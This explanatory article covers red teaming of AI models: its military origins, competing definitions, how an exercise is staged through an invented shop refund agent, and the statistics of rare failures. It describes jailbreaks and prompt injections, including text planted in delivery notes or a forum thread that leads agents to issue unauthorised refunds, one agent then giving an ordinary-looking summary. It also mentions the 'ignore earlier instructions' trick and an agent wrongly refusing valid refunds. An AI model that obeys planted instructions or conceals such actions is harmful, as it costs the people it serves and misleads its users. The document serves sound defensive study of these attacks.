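# Red Teaming of AI Models: Its Purpose, How It Is Staged, and Why It Is Often Skipped

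## What red teaming of AI models is and where it came from

Red teaming of an AI model is the deliberate search for inputs and situations in which the model, or a product built on it, fails or does harm. The searchers, who may be people or other AI models, are called the red team. They work for the system's owner or with the owner's agreement, and they report their findings to the owner. The blue team builds or defends the system. A red-team exercise is a single effort with a goal, a team, a time limit and a final report. OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Anthropic have all published accounts of such exercises, and governments have written the practice into policy. People still disagree about what red teaming achieves and, to some extent, about how to define it.

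### Models and systems

A large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, is a very large collection of numbers, called parameters, used to predict what comes next in a text. The numbers start out random. During training, the developer's computers have the model guess the next word or word fragment in text from an enormous collection, compare the guess with the actual text, and adjust the numbers slightly to make the right continuation likelier. After a vast number of these adjustments, the model can continue a recipe, a court judgment or a computer program. It can continue an abusive rant just as well, because this stage of training doesn't distinguish the text its developer wants from other text. *Red-Teaming in the Public Interest* (2025) uses the common name "foundation models" for models trained on such huge collections, and "generative AI" for the systems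 that use them to produce new content.

Refusals come from a further round of training. The developer collects examples of good answers, including polite refusals of harmful requests, and trains the model to imitate them. People or other models then compare pairs of answers and mark the better one, and the developer adjusts the model to produce more answers like those. The model learns a general tendency to refuse requests that resemble the ones it was trained to refuse, rather than a list of forbidden questions. It may therefore refuse to explain how to kill a frozen program on a laptop, yet answer a harmful question because the wording is unfamiliar.

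Developers therefore add other protections around the model. A filter, often a smaller model, reads each message and blocks certain kinds before they reach the main model. Another filter checks the replies before the user sees them. Developers also monitor each account's history for patterns of misuse, and staff can suspend the account. Measures meant to prevent harm, such as trained refusals, filters and monitoring, are called safeguards. Many products also give the model standing instructions from the company, or tools such as a web browser. The system is the model together with its safeguards, instructions and tools.

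The distinction matters because one model can be used in many systems, and either the model or the system can have weaknesses. Microsoft tested both when it built its search assistant, Bing Chat, on OpenAI's GPT-4. According to *What is Red Teaming?*, a paper from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body to which Microsoft belongs, more than 20 of the company's specialists first tested the model with no Microsoft safeguards added. Later, more than 50 tested Bing Chat with safeguards in place and found risks that were not on the list from the first round.

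### Kinds of failure

A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to do what its safeguards should prevent. In August 2023, thousands of people signed up to test eight language models at the hacker conference DEF CON. One challenge was to make a model expose a fake credit card number. *What Does AI Red-Teaming Actually Mean?*, from the Georgetown University think tank CSET, describes another, which was to get a model to confidently state a wrong answer to a maths problem. That is also a failure, but hardly a jailbreak, because it doesn't bypass a safeguard.

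In a prompt injection, someone hides instructions in material that a model reads, and the model follows them against its user's wishes. For example, a user might ask an assistant to summarise a recipe from a website whose owner has hidden a line in the page telling AI models to recommend a particular olive oil. The injection has worked if the summary recommends the oil. The user is the victim here, whereas in a jailbreak the user is usually the attacker. A threat model states who might cause which harm, to whom and by what means, and it largely determines what a red team will try.

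Many failures happen without an attacker. An out-of-distribution input is unlike those in the model's training data or routine tests. For example, a shop's chatbot tested only on tidy English might receive an unpunctuated complaint written half in Welsh. An edge case is a rare or extreme situation at the margin of what the designers had in mind. For example, a customer born on 29 February might ask when the birthday discount applies this year. The question is worded ordinarily, but the designers may never have considered the situation.

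Neither customer is likely to appear in a benchmark, which is a fixed set of test questions scored the same way for every model. A simple example is a set of school arithmetic problems with an answer key.

### From war games to chatbots

*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) traces the "red" in "red team" to Kriegsspiel, a tabletop war game that the Prussian army adopted in 1812, with blue pieces for Prussia and red for the enemy. By the 1960s, the US military was using "red team" for groups that modelled the behaviour of the Soviet Union, according to *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024).

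Red teams also played enemies other than the Soviet Union. Between 1962 and 1967, senior American officials took part in the Sigma series of Pentagon war games about Vietnam. In the first game of 1964, according to the Hoover Institution, the blue team represented the United States and South Vietnam, the red team North Vietnam and the Viet Cong, and a yellow team communist China. *The Wargames That Prophesized America's Defeat in Vietnam* (Schneider and Ganz, 2024) quotes the 1962 red team as saying, "Our objective was to win even though it might take years." The games repeatedly predicted that bombing would fail and that the war would be long. Schneider and Ganz found little evidence that this changed any key American decision, and no evidence that the results got past Defense Secretary Robert McNamara to President Johnson.

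The military later used the term for much more than teams that play the enemy. The Defense Science Board's *The Role and Status of DoD Red Teaming Activities* (2003), a report by advisers to the US defense secretary, also counts devil's advocates and panels of independent advisers as red teams. Organisations set up all of these teams to challenge their own plans and assumptions. The board's chairman called the Defense Department's record in using them "mixed at best".

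Computer security kept the narrower sense of a red team as a team that plays the attacker. Majumdar and colleagues date the first such teams at the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence service, to the 1980s. In June 1997 an NSA red team took part in a defence exercise called Eligible Receiver 97, playing North Korean, Iranian and Cuban forces trying to make Washington change its policies. It used off-the-shelf equipment and tools anyone could find on the internet. Martelle (2018) recounts in *Eligible Receiver 97* that the team showed it could compromise civilian infrastructure networks and got far enough into the Defense Department's networks to seriously degrade military command and control. Keith Abernethy, who chose the team's targets, said that the defending blue team was on the run by the third day and that the attackers had used only about 30% of what they had.

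This time the warning had consequences. In December 1998 the department set up its first joint cyber command, a forerunner of today's US Cyber Command. The Sigma players had been right too, but the difference may be partly that they made a forecast about a distant war, while the NSA team broke into networks the department was using that week. A real intrusion, known as Solar Sunrise, added to the pressure for change within months of the exercise, so the exercise was not the only cause.

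AI developers borrowed the term "red teaming" from security. In August 2022, OpenAI began recruiting outside experts to test GPT-4, eventually enlisting 41 from fields as different as chemistry and education. Google DeepMind used one language model to write questions for another, called Gopher, and collected about 500,000 that drew offensive replies. In both cases, a person or program supplied text and the model answered, so no one had to break into a computer. CSET noted in its account of the DEF CON event that this is more like stress-testing software than breaking into it. An exercise that consists only of prompts will not reveal whether someone could steal the model or tamper with its training data.

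### Three definitions

The security profession has the strictest definition. The glossary entry *red team* from NIST, the US standards institute, describes a group of people "authorized and organized to emulate a potential adversary's attack" on an organisation's security. The aim is to improve that security by demonstrating what successful attacks do and what works for the defenders. This definition requires both permission and an adversary to emulate. A hiring assistant that ranks equally good applicants lower when their names look foreign does harm without anyone attacking anything, so it falls outside the work of a red team in this sense. The definition also excludes a program that attacks another program, because it covers only groups of people.

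Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023, defines red teaming much more broadly. The order is now defunct, according to AGORA's *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use*, an entry in a database of AI policy documents. The Federal Register published the order's text as *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), which defines AI red teaming as "a structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in ...". The hiring assistant clearly fits this definition, which counts discriminatory outputs as flaws, along with unforeseen behaviour and risks of misuse. Dedicated teams using adversarial methods do the testing "most often", so adversarial methods are not required. The order separately defines an "AI model" as a component, so a developer that tests a bare model has arguably tested only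 part of what the red teaming definition covers.

The main complaint about the definition was that it was too broad. Harley Geiger and Tanvi Chopra, in the Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *AI Hacking in the White House's Executive Order*, warned that its wording arguably covers penetration tests, automated scanning and bug bounties (rewards for outsiders who report flaws), each of which has its own method. Feffer and colleagues objected that the definition does not specify who besides the developer should take part, with what resources, or what should happen to the findings, and they doubted that anyone could base a rule on it.

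The Frontier Model Forum defines red teaming as "a structured process for probing AI systems and products" for harmful capabilities, outputs or threats to infrastructure. This definition covers theft of a model's parameters and the mere ability to do harm more plainly than the executive order does. If a model can give expert help to someone planning a biological attack, that counts as a finding even when no safeguard has failed, and Anthropic's contribution to the forum's paper describes tests for this ability. The definition doesn't require testers to imitate an attacker and doesn't mention independence, so a company's own staff can satisfy it by testing the company's own product.

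The AI usage is therefore looser than the security one but narrower than the military one. Majumdar and colleagues object to the narrowing. They see red teaming as an exercise in critical thinking that should begin before anyone builds the system, by asking whether AI is needed at all, and testing a finished model comes too late for that. Participants from universities, government and companies at a December 2024 CSET workshop generally agreed that red teaming involves adversarial methods, but CSET's *How to Improve AI Red-Teaming* (2025) reports that some dissented even on that point and that there is no agreed best practice. A developer can truthfully say it red-teamed a model whether it gave outside specialists six months or its own staff an afternoon.

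### Benchmarks, penetration tests and audits

A benchmark uses a fixed set of questions and produces a score for comparing models. A red teamer instead adapts each attempt to the model's last answer. This produces a collection of failures, often with little indication of how common they are in ordinary use. Red teaming can also supply material for benchmarks, as when Microsoft used examples from its weekly Bing Chat sessions as seeds for larger measurement sets. Red teams also report an attack success rate, the share of attempts judged to have produced the forbidden result. Unlike a benchmark score, this rate depends heavily on who was attacking and how hard they tried.

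An organisation hires penetration testers to break into a computer system and list the ways in, usually with the defenders' knowledge. A red team starts from a particular adversary and what that adversary would want. In security work it often arrives unannounced, so that the exercise also tests whether anyone notices. Security writers don't all draw the line between the two in the same place. The difference matters to an AI company because a penetration test of its servers could find nothing wrong while the chatbot running on them gave out dangerous advice.

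An audit checks an organisation against stated requirements, and the organisation can pass or fail. Feffer and colleagues cite an older warning from the security literature that red teaming "is not an audit", and that people who treat it as one may share less about possible weaknesses. That seems right, because an engineer who expects a verdict has a reason to keep quiet about the part of the system that worries them most. Red teaming also has no obvious pass mark since, as CSET points out, it can prove that a weakness exists but cannot guarantee that none does. Yet companies and governments look to it for help in judging whether a model is fit for release.

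Four views of its worth follow from this:

- Red teaming earns its cost because people and programs that are trying to make a system fail will find rare and serious failures that fixed tests miss.
- Its chief value is as evidence for a decision, which means that the results must arrive before release and be able to delay it.
- It gives false reassurance, because companies, regulators and the public take a completed exercise as a sign of safety when it shows only what one team found in the time it had.
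- Developers would do better to put the effort into automated tests that they can repeat on every version, and into monitoring what happens once real people use the system.

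## How a red-team exercise is staged

There is no standard way to run a red-team exercise, but most follow roughly the same course. Ofcom's *Red Teaming for GenAI Harms* (2024), a discussion paper from the UK communications regulator, divides it into planning, attacking, analysing the results and acting on them. The organisers set a goal and a threat model, choose which version of the system to test, recruit a team, and give it instructions and an interface. The team probes the system, grades what it finds and writes a report. The system's owner then decides what to fix, has the fixes retested, and turns the findings into tests it can repeat on later versions.

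In this invented example, an online kitchenware shop wants to launch a customer-service agent, a language model that can take actions as well as answer questions. The agent can look up orders, read couriers' delivery notes, and refund up to £150 without asking a human.

### Goal and threat model

Microsoft has had an AI red team since 2018, and by October 2024 it had tested more than 100 products. The team's paper, *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025), advises starting from the damage a failure could do and working back to how someone could cause it. The possible damage depends on what the system can do and where people use it. The same model carries far more risk when it summarises patient records than when it helps with short stories. The shop's agent can give away money, so the exercise concentrates on refunds. The shop leaves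 testing on chemical weapons to the developer of the underlying model, which has the specialists to do it.

The threat model comes next. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) recommends pairing each area of testing with a question: "risks of what, to whom, posed by whom or what?" OpenAI's staff usually pick the first areas because they have seen the early test results. Outside experts then refine the list or add to it.

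The shop plans for three kinds of people. A dishonest customer with an ordinary account and a free evening wants a refund the shop doesn't owe. An outsider wants to interfere with other people's orders by planting text the agent will read. An honest customer with a valid claim may not get the money back. Microsoft's red team also plays ordinary users like the honest customer. Bullwinkel and colleagues think harmful content is probably worse when a user runs into it by accident than when an attacker extracts it.

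Feffer and colleagues drew up a list of questions for organisers to answer before, during and after an exercise. Beforehand, organisers should be able to say which version they are testing, what safeguards it already has, which weakness they are looking for and why they chose it. They should also say who is on the team, what its blind spots might be, what would count as success, and how much risk they will accept. The questions for the exercise itself cover instructions, access, methods and tools, and whether the team's resources realistically match the adversary's. The questions for afterwards cover who sees the report, what the exercise cost, who must make the fixes, and how to tell whether they work.

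The question about acceptable risk is the easiest to put off, but a limit chosen after the results are in is easy to loosen. The shop therefore sets two limits in advance. It will not launch if an outsider can access another customer's order, however rarely the attack works. It will tolerate wrongly paid refunds only if fewer than 1 in 100 attempts to get one succeed.

### Keeping the test and the testers safe

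An agent that can issue refunds could issue real ones during a test, so the shop's engineer builds a sealed copy of the system with 500 made-up customers, a dummy payment service, and no connection to the company's email or the internet. The engineer can stop the test at any time. The testers get written permission for the planned tests, which also protects them if someone mistakes their work for a real attack.

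Ahmad and colleagues warn that a little-known jailbreak can help attackers if it leaks, so they call for tight control over who sees such findings. The law also restricts some tests. Ofcom points out that making or possessing child sexual abuse material is a crime in the UK, so companies cannot test directly whether a model will produce it without risking prosecution.

Some testers spend their days reading hateful or violent text. One of Ofcom's interviewees said people often reach a "saturation point" after 20 hours of reviewing such material. This suggests that overworked testers are likely to miss things as well as suffer. Ahmad and colleagues recommend informed consent, fair pay and mental health support. When the social media company Snap tested its image tools with HackerOne, a firm that organises outside hackers, their platform blurred harmful images until a tester chose to look. The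 shop's testers mostly impersonate angry customers, which is milder, but the shop still limits reviewing to four hours a day and lets anyone drop a role without giving a reason.

### Which version to test

Ahmad and colleagues describe four levels of access to a model, each of which reveals some things and hides others.

| Version | What testers can learn | What they may miss |
|---|---|---|
| Before release, without safeguards | What the model can do at an early stage, in time to influence its later training | How safe the finished product will be, and some of its abilities, because a model at this stage is hard to use |
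| Before release, with some safeguards | Whether trained refusals hold, and what abilities the later training has added | How safe the finished product will be |
| Before release, with safeguards on both model and system | Whether filters and other protections around the model hold | Whether monitoring and account enforcement would catch misuse |
| After release | How the whole product behaves, including monitoring and enforcement | The chance to find a failure before users do |

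Findings from an early version of a model can be obsolete by the time the company has improved it and added safeguards. But when testers get access late, a filter that blocks an attack also stops them from learning whether the model would have resisted it.

The shop chooses to test the version with all its safeguards, but turns the filters off for one day to see how the model performs without them. The shop's fraud department will monitor refunds only after launch, so the exercise cannot show whether anyone would notice fifty suspicious refunds in one night.

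### Who does the testing

An in-house team knows the product, can start early, and can work with material that the company would not show outsiders, but it is limited by what its members know. Microsoft acknowledged this limit in July 2026, when it launched its External Red Team Alliance (EXTRA). According to Microsoft's *Enhancing AI security through global AI red teaming*, finding many of the most dangerous failures requires specialist, linguistic or regional knowledge that no single internal team can fully supply. The company is building a network of specialists who can join particular exercises, and it gave unrestricted gifts to 18 university labs on six continents. The labs don't owe Microsoft any testing in return, and the gift that NYU (2026) reported was fairly small, at $25,000.

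A red team that tests in only one language can miss weaknesses that appear in others. *SG AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge 2026 Key Observations* (2026), published by IMDA, Singapore's media and technology regulator, describes an attempt during a public challenge to extract a secret phrase from a model. This took 1.09 hours and 58 techniques in English, but only a simple question in Khmer. An English-speaking team would have concluded that the secret was fairly well protected. However, Bullwinkel and colleagues found that safety training done only in English carried over surprisingly well to Chinese, Spanish and Dutch in Microsoft's Phi-3.5 models, so the problem may be worst in languages with little training data.

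Hired experts can judge answers that other testers can't, such as whether a laboratory procedure would actually work. Ofcom reports that OpenAI's outside experts on GPT-4 each spent 10 to 40 hours testing it over six months, apparently for about $100 an hour, or $1,000 to $4,000 per expert, not counting the staff who managed them. The dangers these experts look for depend largely on whom the company chooses. Ahmad and colleagues note that early access to a model can also give experts an unfair advantage in their own research or business.

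Crowd workers are cheaper by the hour and produce much more material. Anthropic paid 324 of them $15 to $20 an hour, and over eight months they made 38,961 attacks, about 120 each. Feffer and colleagues found that crowd workers typically had 30 to 50 minutes per task and tended to return to harms that were easy to produce, so harder kinds of attack may have gone untested.

The 2023 event at DEF CON had the same problem on a larger scale. Each participant had 50 minutes at one of 156 laptops to attempt as many of 21 challenges as possible, according to the organisers' announcement on Business Wire, *More Than 2,200 Participants Exchange More Than 165,000 Messages*. The organisers' slides, *Generative Red Team Challenge*, list 2,244 participants and 17,469 conversations with the models. In 2,350 of these conversations, participants tried to extract a hidden credit card number, and in only 275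 they tried to get false information about citizens' rights. Participants submitted 6,384 conversations as successes and the organisers accepted 2,702, which is 42% of those submitted (the slides give 45.39%) and only 15% of all conversations.

The organisers published a fuller transparency report in 2024. ITPro Today gives its success rates for submitted attempts, which were 76% for faulty maths and 61% for invented geography, but 20% for getting a model to excuse human rights violations. The well-known trick of telling a model to ignore its earlier instructions failed all 580 times. Starting from a false premise worked much better. One participant asked how the world economy was affected by Qatar being the biggest iron producer, and the chatbot described the country's large reserves of high-quality ore, although Qatar is not a significant producer. An honest user with no hacking skills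 could easily cause the same failure.

The figures are of little use for judging individual products. OODA Loop's *Findings from the DEFCON31 AI Village Inaugural Generative AI Red Team Challenge* (2024), which reprints parts of the transparency report, says that the data did not identify the companies behind the models. Some companies supplied research models that had little safety training, while others supplied complete systems with extra protections. A failure could therefore mean that a safeguard had not worked or that the model had few safeguards.

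The next year's event at DEF CON was narrower and stricter. CSET's *Revisiting AI Red Teaming* (2024) says participants tested a single model against the published account of how it should behave. They had to show that an input was statistically likely to cause a failure, not just that it had produced one bad answer. Judges graded the reports by hand through the weekend.

A bounty programme pays for results instead of time. Snap gave its hackers about a hundred descriptions of forbidden images and paid them for each weakness they found. A member of Snap's AI safety team was surprised that many of them got past the filters through creativity and persistence despite knowing little about AI. Gray Swan (2025), a company that runs such contests, held one with the UK's AI Security Institute in which participants made 1.8 million attempts against 22 models and succeeded 62,000 times. The prizes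 came to $171,800, or less than $3 per success, excluding the cost of running the contest. Bounties are cheap partly because unsuccessful participants earn nothing. Participants also focus on what wins prizes, which in Gray Swan's contest was a list of 44 specific behaviours.

The shop can't afford a contest and has no red team of its own, so it puts together six people: a lead, an engineer, a fraud analyst, an experienced customer-service worker, and two hired security testers. The lead, the engineer and the two testers work 40 hours each, and the other two people work 30 each, for a total of 220 hours over two weeks. Ofcom's own fictional example is larger. In it, a social media company tests a chatbot for content promoting eating disorders, which Ofcom estimated would take 12 people a combined 143 working days. Only 55 of those days are spent running the attacks, and the rest are spent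 on planning, analysis and writing up.

### Instructions and probing

The testers need to know what the system is for, what safeguards it has, which risks matter most and how to record their results. Ahmad and colleagues say that OpenAI often leaves instructions open when it is looking for unfamiliar risks and makes them more specific when it already has a threat model. The interface also affects what testers can do. A product's normal chat window lets them see what a user would see, a direct programming connection lets them send many inputs quickly, and a specialised platform can display several answers side by side. The shop gives its testers the normal chat window and a log of every action the agent takes, because the agent can issue a refund during a conversation that looks harmless.

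The wording of instructions can change the results considerably. Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, took instructions from five real exercises and rewrote them for three kinds of harm, each at three levels of detail. They gave the resulting 45 sets to the same attacking model, which used each set to make 100 attacks on each of five target models, or 22,500 attacks in all. Very general and very specific descriptions of the harm both led to more successful attacks than moderately detailed ones. Success rates were higher for instructions that included examples and lower for those that defined the harm.

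This doesn't show that definitions are bad, because the examples and definitions came with the five original templates, and other differences between the templates could explain part of the effect. The attackers were also models, and people may respond differently. Ofcom advises companies to define the harm clearly, and without a definition two graders could easily disagree about the same answer. The shop gives the testers examples and keeps the detailed definitions for the graders.

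Bullwinkel and colleagues found that simple methods of probing a model often work as well as mathematically sophisticated ones, which usually require access to the model's internals that real attackers don't have. They also recommend attacking the whole system. In one Microsoft exercise, testers extracted private user data by combining several weaknesses, none of which would have been enough alone.

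The shop's fraud analyst notices that the agent seems to believe customers who mention earlier conversations with staff. The team tests this on 40 orders. The hired testers focus on the delivery notes, while the customer-service worker goes through the most awkward honest complaints of the past year. By the end of the second week, the team has three findings.

| Finding | Failures | Grade | Decision |
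|---|---|---|---|
| The agent pays a refund because the customer falsely claims that staff approved it | 14 of 40 attempts | High | Fix before launch |
| Text planted in a delivery note makes the agent refund someone else's order | 3 of 60 attempts | Critical | Launch without access to delivery notes |
| The agent refuses a valid refund because the order arrived in two parcels | 9 of 30 attempts | Medium | Launch, pass these cases to staff, and fix within a month |

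*DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (2026) describes a test in which the user asked an agent running on OpenAI's GPT-5.2 to summarise a thread on a telecoms forum. An attack planted through the thread led the agent to refund a gift-card order that was supposed to be non-refundable. The agent then gave the user an ordinary-looking summary.

### Attack success rates

For the false claim of approval, the attack success rate is 14 out of 40, or 35%. Success is easy to judge here because it means a refund went through, whereas people dispute what counts as a success when the forbidden result is, say, an offensive remark.

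The measured success rate can vary widely with the attacker. In *Effective Red-Teaming of Policy-Adherent Agents*, Nakash, Kour and colleagues at IBM (2025) tested customer-service agents that had to follow an airline's rules on matters such as cancellations. They counted an attack as successful only if the agent took the specific forbidden action, so an attack that just confused the agent into doing nothing was a failure. Against an agent running on GPT-4o, a generic jailbreak succeeded 35% of the time, a simulated customer who just asked for forbidden things succeeded 42.5% of the time, and an attacking program that first studied the airline's rules and planned around them succeeded 70% of the time. The test used only 20 airline scenarios, so the exact figures are uncertain, but a company that had tried only the generic jailbreak would have thought its agent about twice as safe as it was.

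A real attacker can also try more than once. Nakash and colleagues ran each scenario four times and calculated the chance that at least one of several tries would succeed. If an attack succeeds in c out of n runs, the chance of at least one success among k runs picked at random is:

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. If one run in four succeeds, a single try has a 25% chance of success. Three of the six possible pairs of runs miss the successful one, so two tries have a 50% chance. For the program that analyzed the airline's rules, the success rate rose from 70% with one try to 79.2% with two.

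The planted note worked in 3 of 60 attempts, or 5%. At that rate, if each attempt is independent, 20 attempts have a 64% chance of at least one success, and someone who can write one delivery note can probably write 20. The estimate is rough, because the results are compatible with a true rate of anywhere from about 1% to 14%.

### Severity

A success rate doesn't measure how much harm each successful attack does, so many teams grade severity separately, on a scale such as low, medium and high. Ahmad and colleagues ask testers to record how they chose the grade so that someone else can check it.

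A more elaborate scoring scheme comes from Scale AI, a company that sells red teaming. In *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse*, Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli (2026) score the user's request separately from how much closer the answer brought the user to causing harm. Graders score the request before they see the answer, because a harmless answer can make a malicious request look innocent. The two scores together give a grade of critical, high or medium. If a model supplies a working tool for finding security holes, the grade is medium when the user wanted to check their own code and critical when the user named a victim. Refusing a legitimate request also counts as a failure.

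The shop can't simply copy this, because a dishonest refund request can look like an honest one. It grades each finding by who gets hurt, how badly, and how easily someone could repeat it. The false claim of approval is graded high because it costs the shop up to £150 each time and any customer could try it. The planted note gets the only critical grade, although it succeeded least often, because it lets a stranger interfere with the orders of people who never spoke to the agent. The finding about the customer with two parcels is graded medium because the customer can still phone the shop.

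### Writing up the findings

Microsoft's red team describes each finding under five headings: the system, the actor (the person the testers are imitating), the methods used, the weakness that made the attack possible, and the impact. For the planted note, the system is the whole refund agent, the actor is an outsider, and the method is a prompt injection. The weakness is that the agent treats text from a courier as an instruction from the shop, and the impact is a refund on a stranger's order. Recording the weakness separately helps the shop see what to repair. If the report recorded only the wording of the successful note, the shop might block only that wording.

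In one of Microsoft's cases, which had little to do with language models, the system was an AI application that processed video and the actor was a malicious user. The testers examined the services behind the application and uploaded a specially made video file. The weakness was an outdated version of FFmpeg, a widely used video-processing program, which could be made to request material from inside the company's network. The impact was that an attacker might reach internal resources and gain privileges a user shouldn't have. The application's owners updated FFmpeg and moved it into an isolated environment without network access.

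Testing only the model would have missed this. Bullwinkel and colleagues take it as a warning that new AI products still have old security problems. They also argue that automation lets a team cover more ground, but people still have to decide what matters and judge unfamiliar harms. Harmful content is also harder to assess than an ordinary software flaw, because the same prompt may produce it one time and not the next. When testing an image generator for gender bias, Microsoft's team therefore ran each prompt 50 times and labelled the people in the pictures by hand.

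A report should also list what the team didn't test. Feffer and colleagues recommend naming any significant risks that testers knowingly left untested, so that readers can tell whether the exercise covered their own use of the system. The shop's report says that nobody tested the agent in languages other than English or checked whether the fraud department would notice an attack.

### Fixing, retesting and keeping the tests

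Microsoft's red team identifies risks, and the teams that make the products are responsible for fixing them. They can retrain the model, add or adjust filters, restrict what the system can do, or delay the release. Ofcom heard from experts that some companies skip this step because they are eager to launch. It also heard that companies are less likely to act on a weakness that takes a long conversation to exploit, such as one with more than 20 exchanges, because ordinary users rarely behave like that. This reasoning makes sense for accidental harm but not for deliberate attacks, because an attacker may be willing to persist for that long.

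Sometimes a company has to decide what the right behaviour is before it can fix a problem. Testers of OpenAI's GPT-4o found that the model occasionally imitated the user's voice when it answered. Ahmad and colleagues explain that OpenAI decided the assistant should use only its preset voices, then built a safeguard and a test to detect departures from them.

The shop addresses the false claim of approval by changing the refund software so that it pays only when the order record shows a return or an approval. This is more dependable than telling the model to be suspicious, because a customer can't persuade the software. The shop addresses the planted note by removing the agent's access to delivery notes. This makes the agent slightly less useful, and the shop will need to run another exercise before restoring access.

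*AI Security Priorities* (2026) recommends that AI laboratories facing very capable attackers set deadlines based on severity, retest to confirm that fixes work, and adopt criteria for deciding when a finding points to a wider problem that one patch won't solve. Microsoft ran repeated rounds of attack and repair on its Phi-3 models, and Bullwinkel and colleagues warn that a repair can introduce new risks.

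The shop's team makes 300 new attempts with false claims of approval, and all of them fail. If the true success rate were still 1%, 300 straight failures would have only about a 5% chance, so the fix probably meets the shop's limit. But the order record has room for only one return, so the new check blocks honest customers whose goods came in two parcels. The agent wrongly refuses 21 of 30 valid claims, up from 9. The shop had been willing to launch with 9 wrongful refusals but not with 21, so it postpones the launch by a week, adds room for a second return, and tests all three findings again.

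It then saves the attacks and the honest complaints as a fixed set of tests for every new version. OpenAI did something similar on a larger scale with its image generator DALL-E 3. Red teamers had found prompts that produced misleading, sexual and self-harm images, and OpenAI had GPT-4 write many more like them. A classifier, a program that sorts text into categories, then checked whether the system refused each forbidden request or rewrote it into an acceptable one. Such tests are much easier to repeat than the original exercise, but they detect only failures like those already found. Ofcom therefore recommends a new exercise after every major change to a system. For the shop, giving the agent its delivery notes back would be such a change.

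## The case for red teaming as a search for rare failures

The kitchenware shop could have run a few thousand old customer messages through its agent, counted the wrong refunds, and launched if there were few enough. That would have been easier than having people pose as dishonest customers or plant text in a delivery note, but it would only have measured how the agent handles the kinds of message the shop already gets. The first argument for red teaming is that the worst failures probably involve other kinds of input.

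### Familiar and unfamiliar inputs

Training corrects only the mistakes a model makes on its training examples. In *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022) point out that training can miss a failure in two ways. The input that triggers it may be unlike anything in training, because circumstances have changed or because someone deliberately searched for it. Or the input may be familiar in kind but too rare to have appeared in training. The paper, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, concerns settings where a single failure could be catastrophic, so good average performance offers little reassurance.

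A widely used system will meet unfamiliar inputs sooner or later. Ordinary users supply many of them because there are so many users. Attackers supply more on purpose and concentrate on whatever works. The system also creates some itself. A chatbot generates each reply from the whole conversation, including its own earlier replies, so after twenty exchanges it is continuing a text that it largely wrote. An agent's actions also change what it sees next. If the shop's agent refunds one parcel out of two, it must deal with a half-refunded order, a case that perhaps nobody tested.

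High scores on well-known tests don't reliably carry over to new ones. *An Exam for Active Observers*, a July 2026 paper, reports results for three people and six models on 85 visual puzzles, such as counting tangled loops. The people averaged 96.1%. The best model, GPT-5.5, solved nine puzzles, and Claude Fable 5 solved three despite its strong results in reasoning and coding. Newer models may do better. These failures were common once someone had written the right puzzles, and a fixed test was enough to expose them. The results therefore support the claim that familiar scores can mislead, but they don't show that red teaming is necessary.

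### The arithmetic of rare failures

The argument for a red team is stronger when failures are rare. Suppose, with invented figures, that a chatbot fails badly in 1 of every 100,000 conversations. Its developer tests it on 10,000 conversations picked at random from the kind that users have. The chance of seeing at least one failure is:

1 − (1 − 1/100,000)^10,000 ≈ 9.5%

So the developer will probably see nothing wrong. But if the chatbot then has 10 million conversations a day, it will fail about 100 times a day.

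A clean result does rule out high failure rates. If the true rate is p, the chance that n independent tests all go well is (1 − p)^n. By the usual 95% standard, the highest rate still compatible with a clean result is the one that would produce such a result only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so p ≈ 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 10,000 clean tests, the failure rate could still be as high as about 3 in 10,000, which would mean 3,000 failures a day. Lowering the limit to 1 in 100,000 would take 300,000 clean tests. If a person needs two minutes to grade each one, that is 10,000 hours, or more than five years for one full-time employee. The calculation also assumes that the tests resemble real use and that the grader recognises a failure.

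A red team tests where it expects failures. Suppose it suspects that the chatbot goes wrong when a user switches language halfway through a conversation. If the chatbot does fail in 1 of every 100 such conversations, the chance of finding the failure within 300 tries is 1 − 0.99^300, or about 95%, and the grading takes ten hours. This saves time only if the team guesses well. If it suspects the wrong thing, it could make 300 tries and learn only that those conversations seem fairly safe.

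Even a successful search does not reveal how often the failure happens in ordinary use. That rate is the share of conversations in which users switch language, multiplied by the failure rate within those conversations, and the red team has measured only the second number. If that failure rate is 1 in 100 and 1 conversation in 1,000 involves a switch, the overall rate is 1 in 100,000. If 1 conversation in 10 involves a switch, the overall rate is 1 in 1,000, and the developer has an emergency. For accidental failures, developers can often estimate the share of conversations with a switch from past conversations. Past conversations are less useful for predicting attacks, because someone who learns of the weakness may switch language in every conversation.

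*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark of the same name, which Google DeepMind released in November 2026 and built by searching for questions that AI models get wrong. The team started from simple mistakes by AI models that people had shared on social media, worked out which basic skills were involved, and wrote new questions for each skill. A question qualified only if at least one of five models got it wrong at least once in four tries. One question asks how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The exam has 544 questions in 136 families, each made up of an original and three variations in wording, objects or layout (Faisal, 2026, *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*).

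The five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. When they had to be right across repeated tries and variations, they averaged 85.8%. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra did best, with 92.4%. Some of the drop is due to compounding, since a model that is right 97% of the time and makes mistakes at random gets four answers in a row right only 89% of the time. But a business that relies on a model for routine work faces the same compounding.

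Because Kelly and colleagues selected questions that had already caused trouble, the scores don't show how often models make such mistakes in everyday use. DeepMind is still looking for more, and offered $50,000 in prizes in a three-week public hunt for tasks that leading models fail, according to Rojas (2026), in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*.

### Forecasting from small samples

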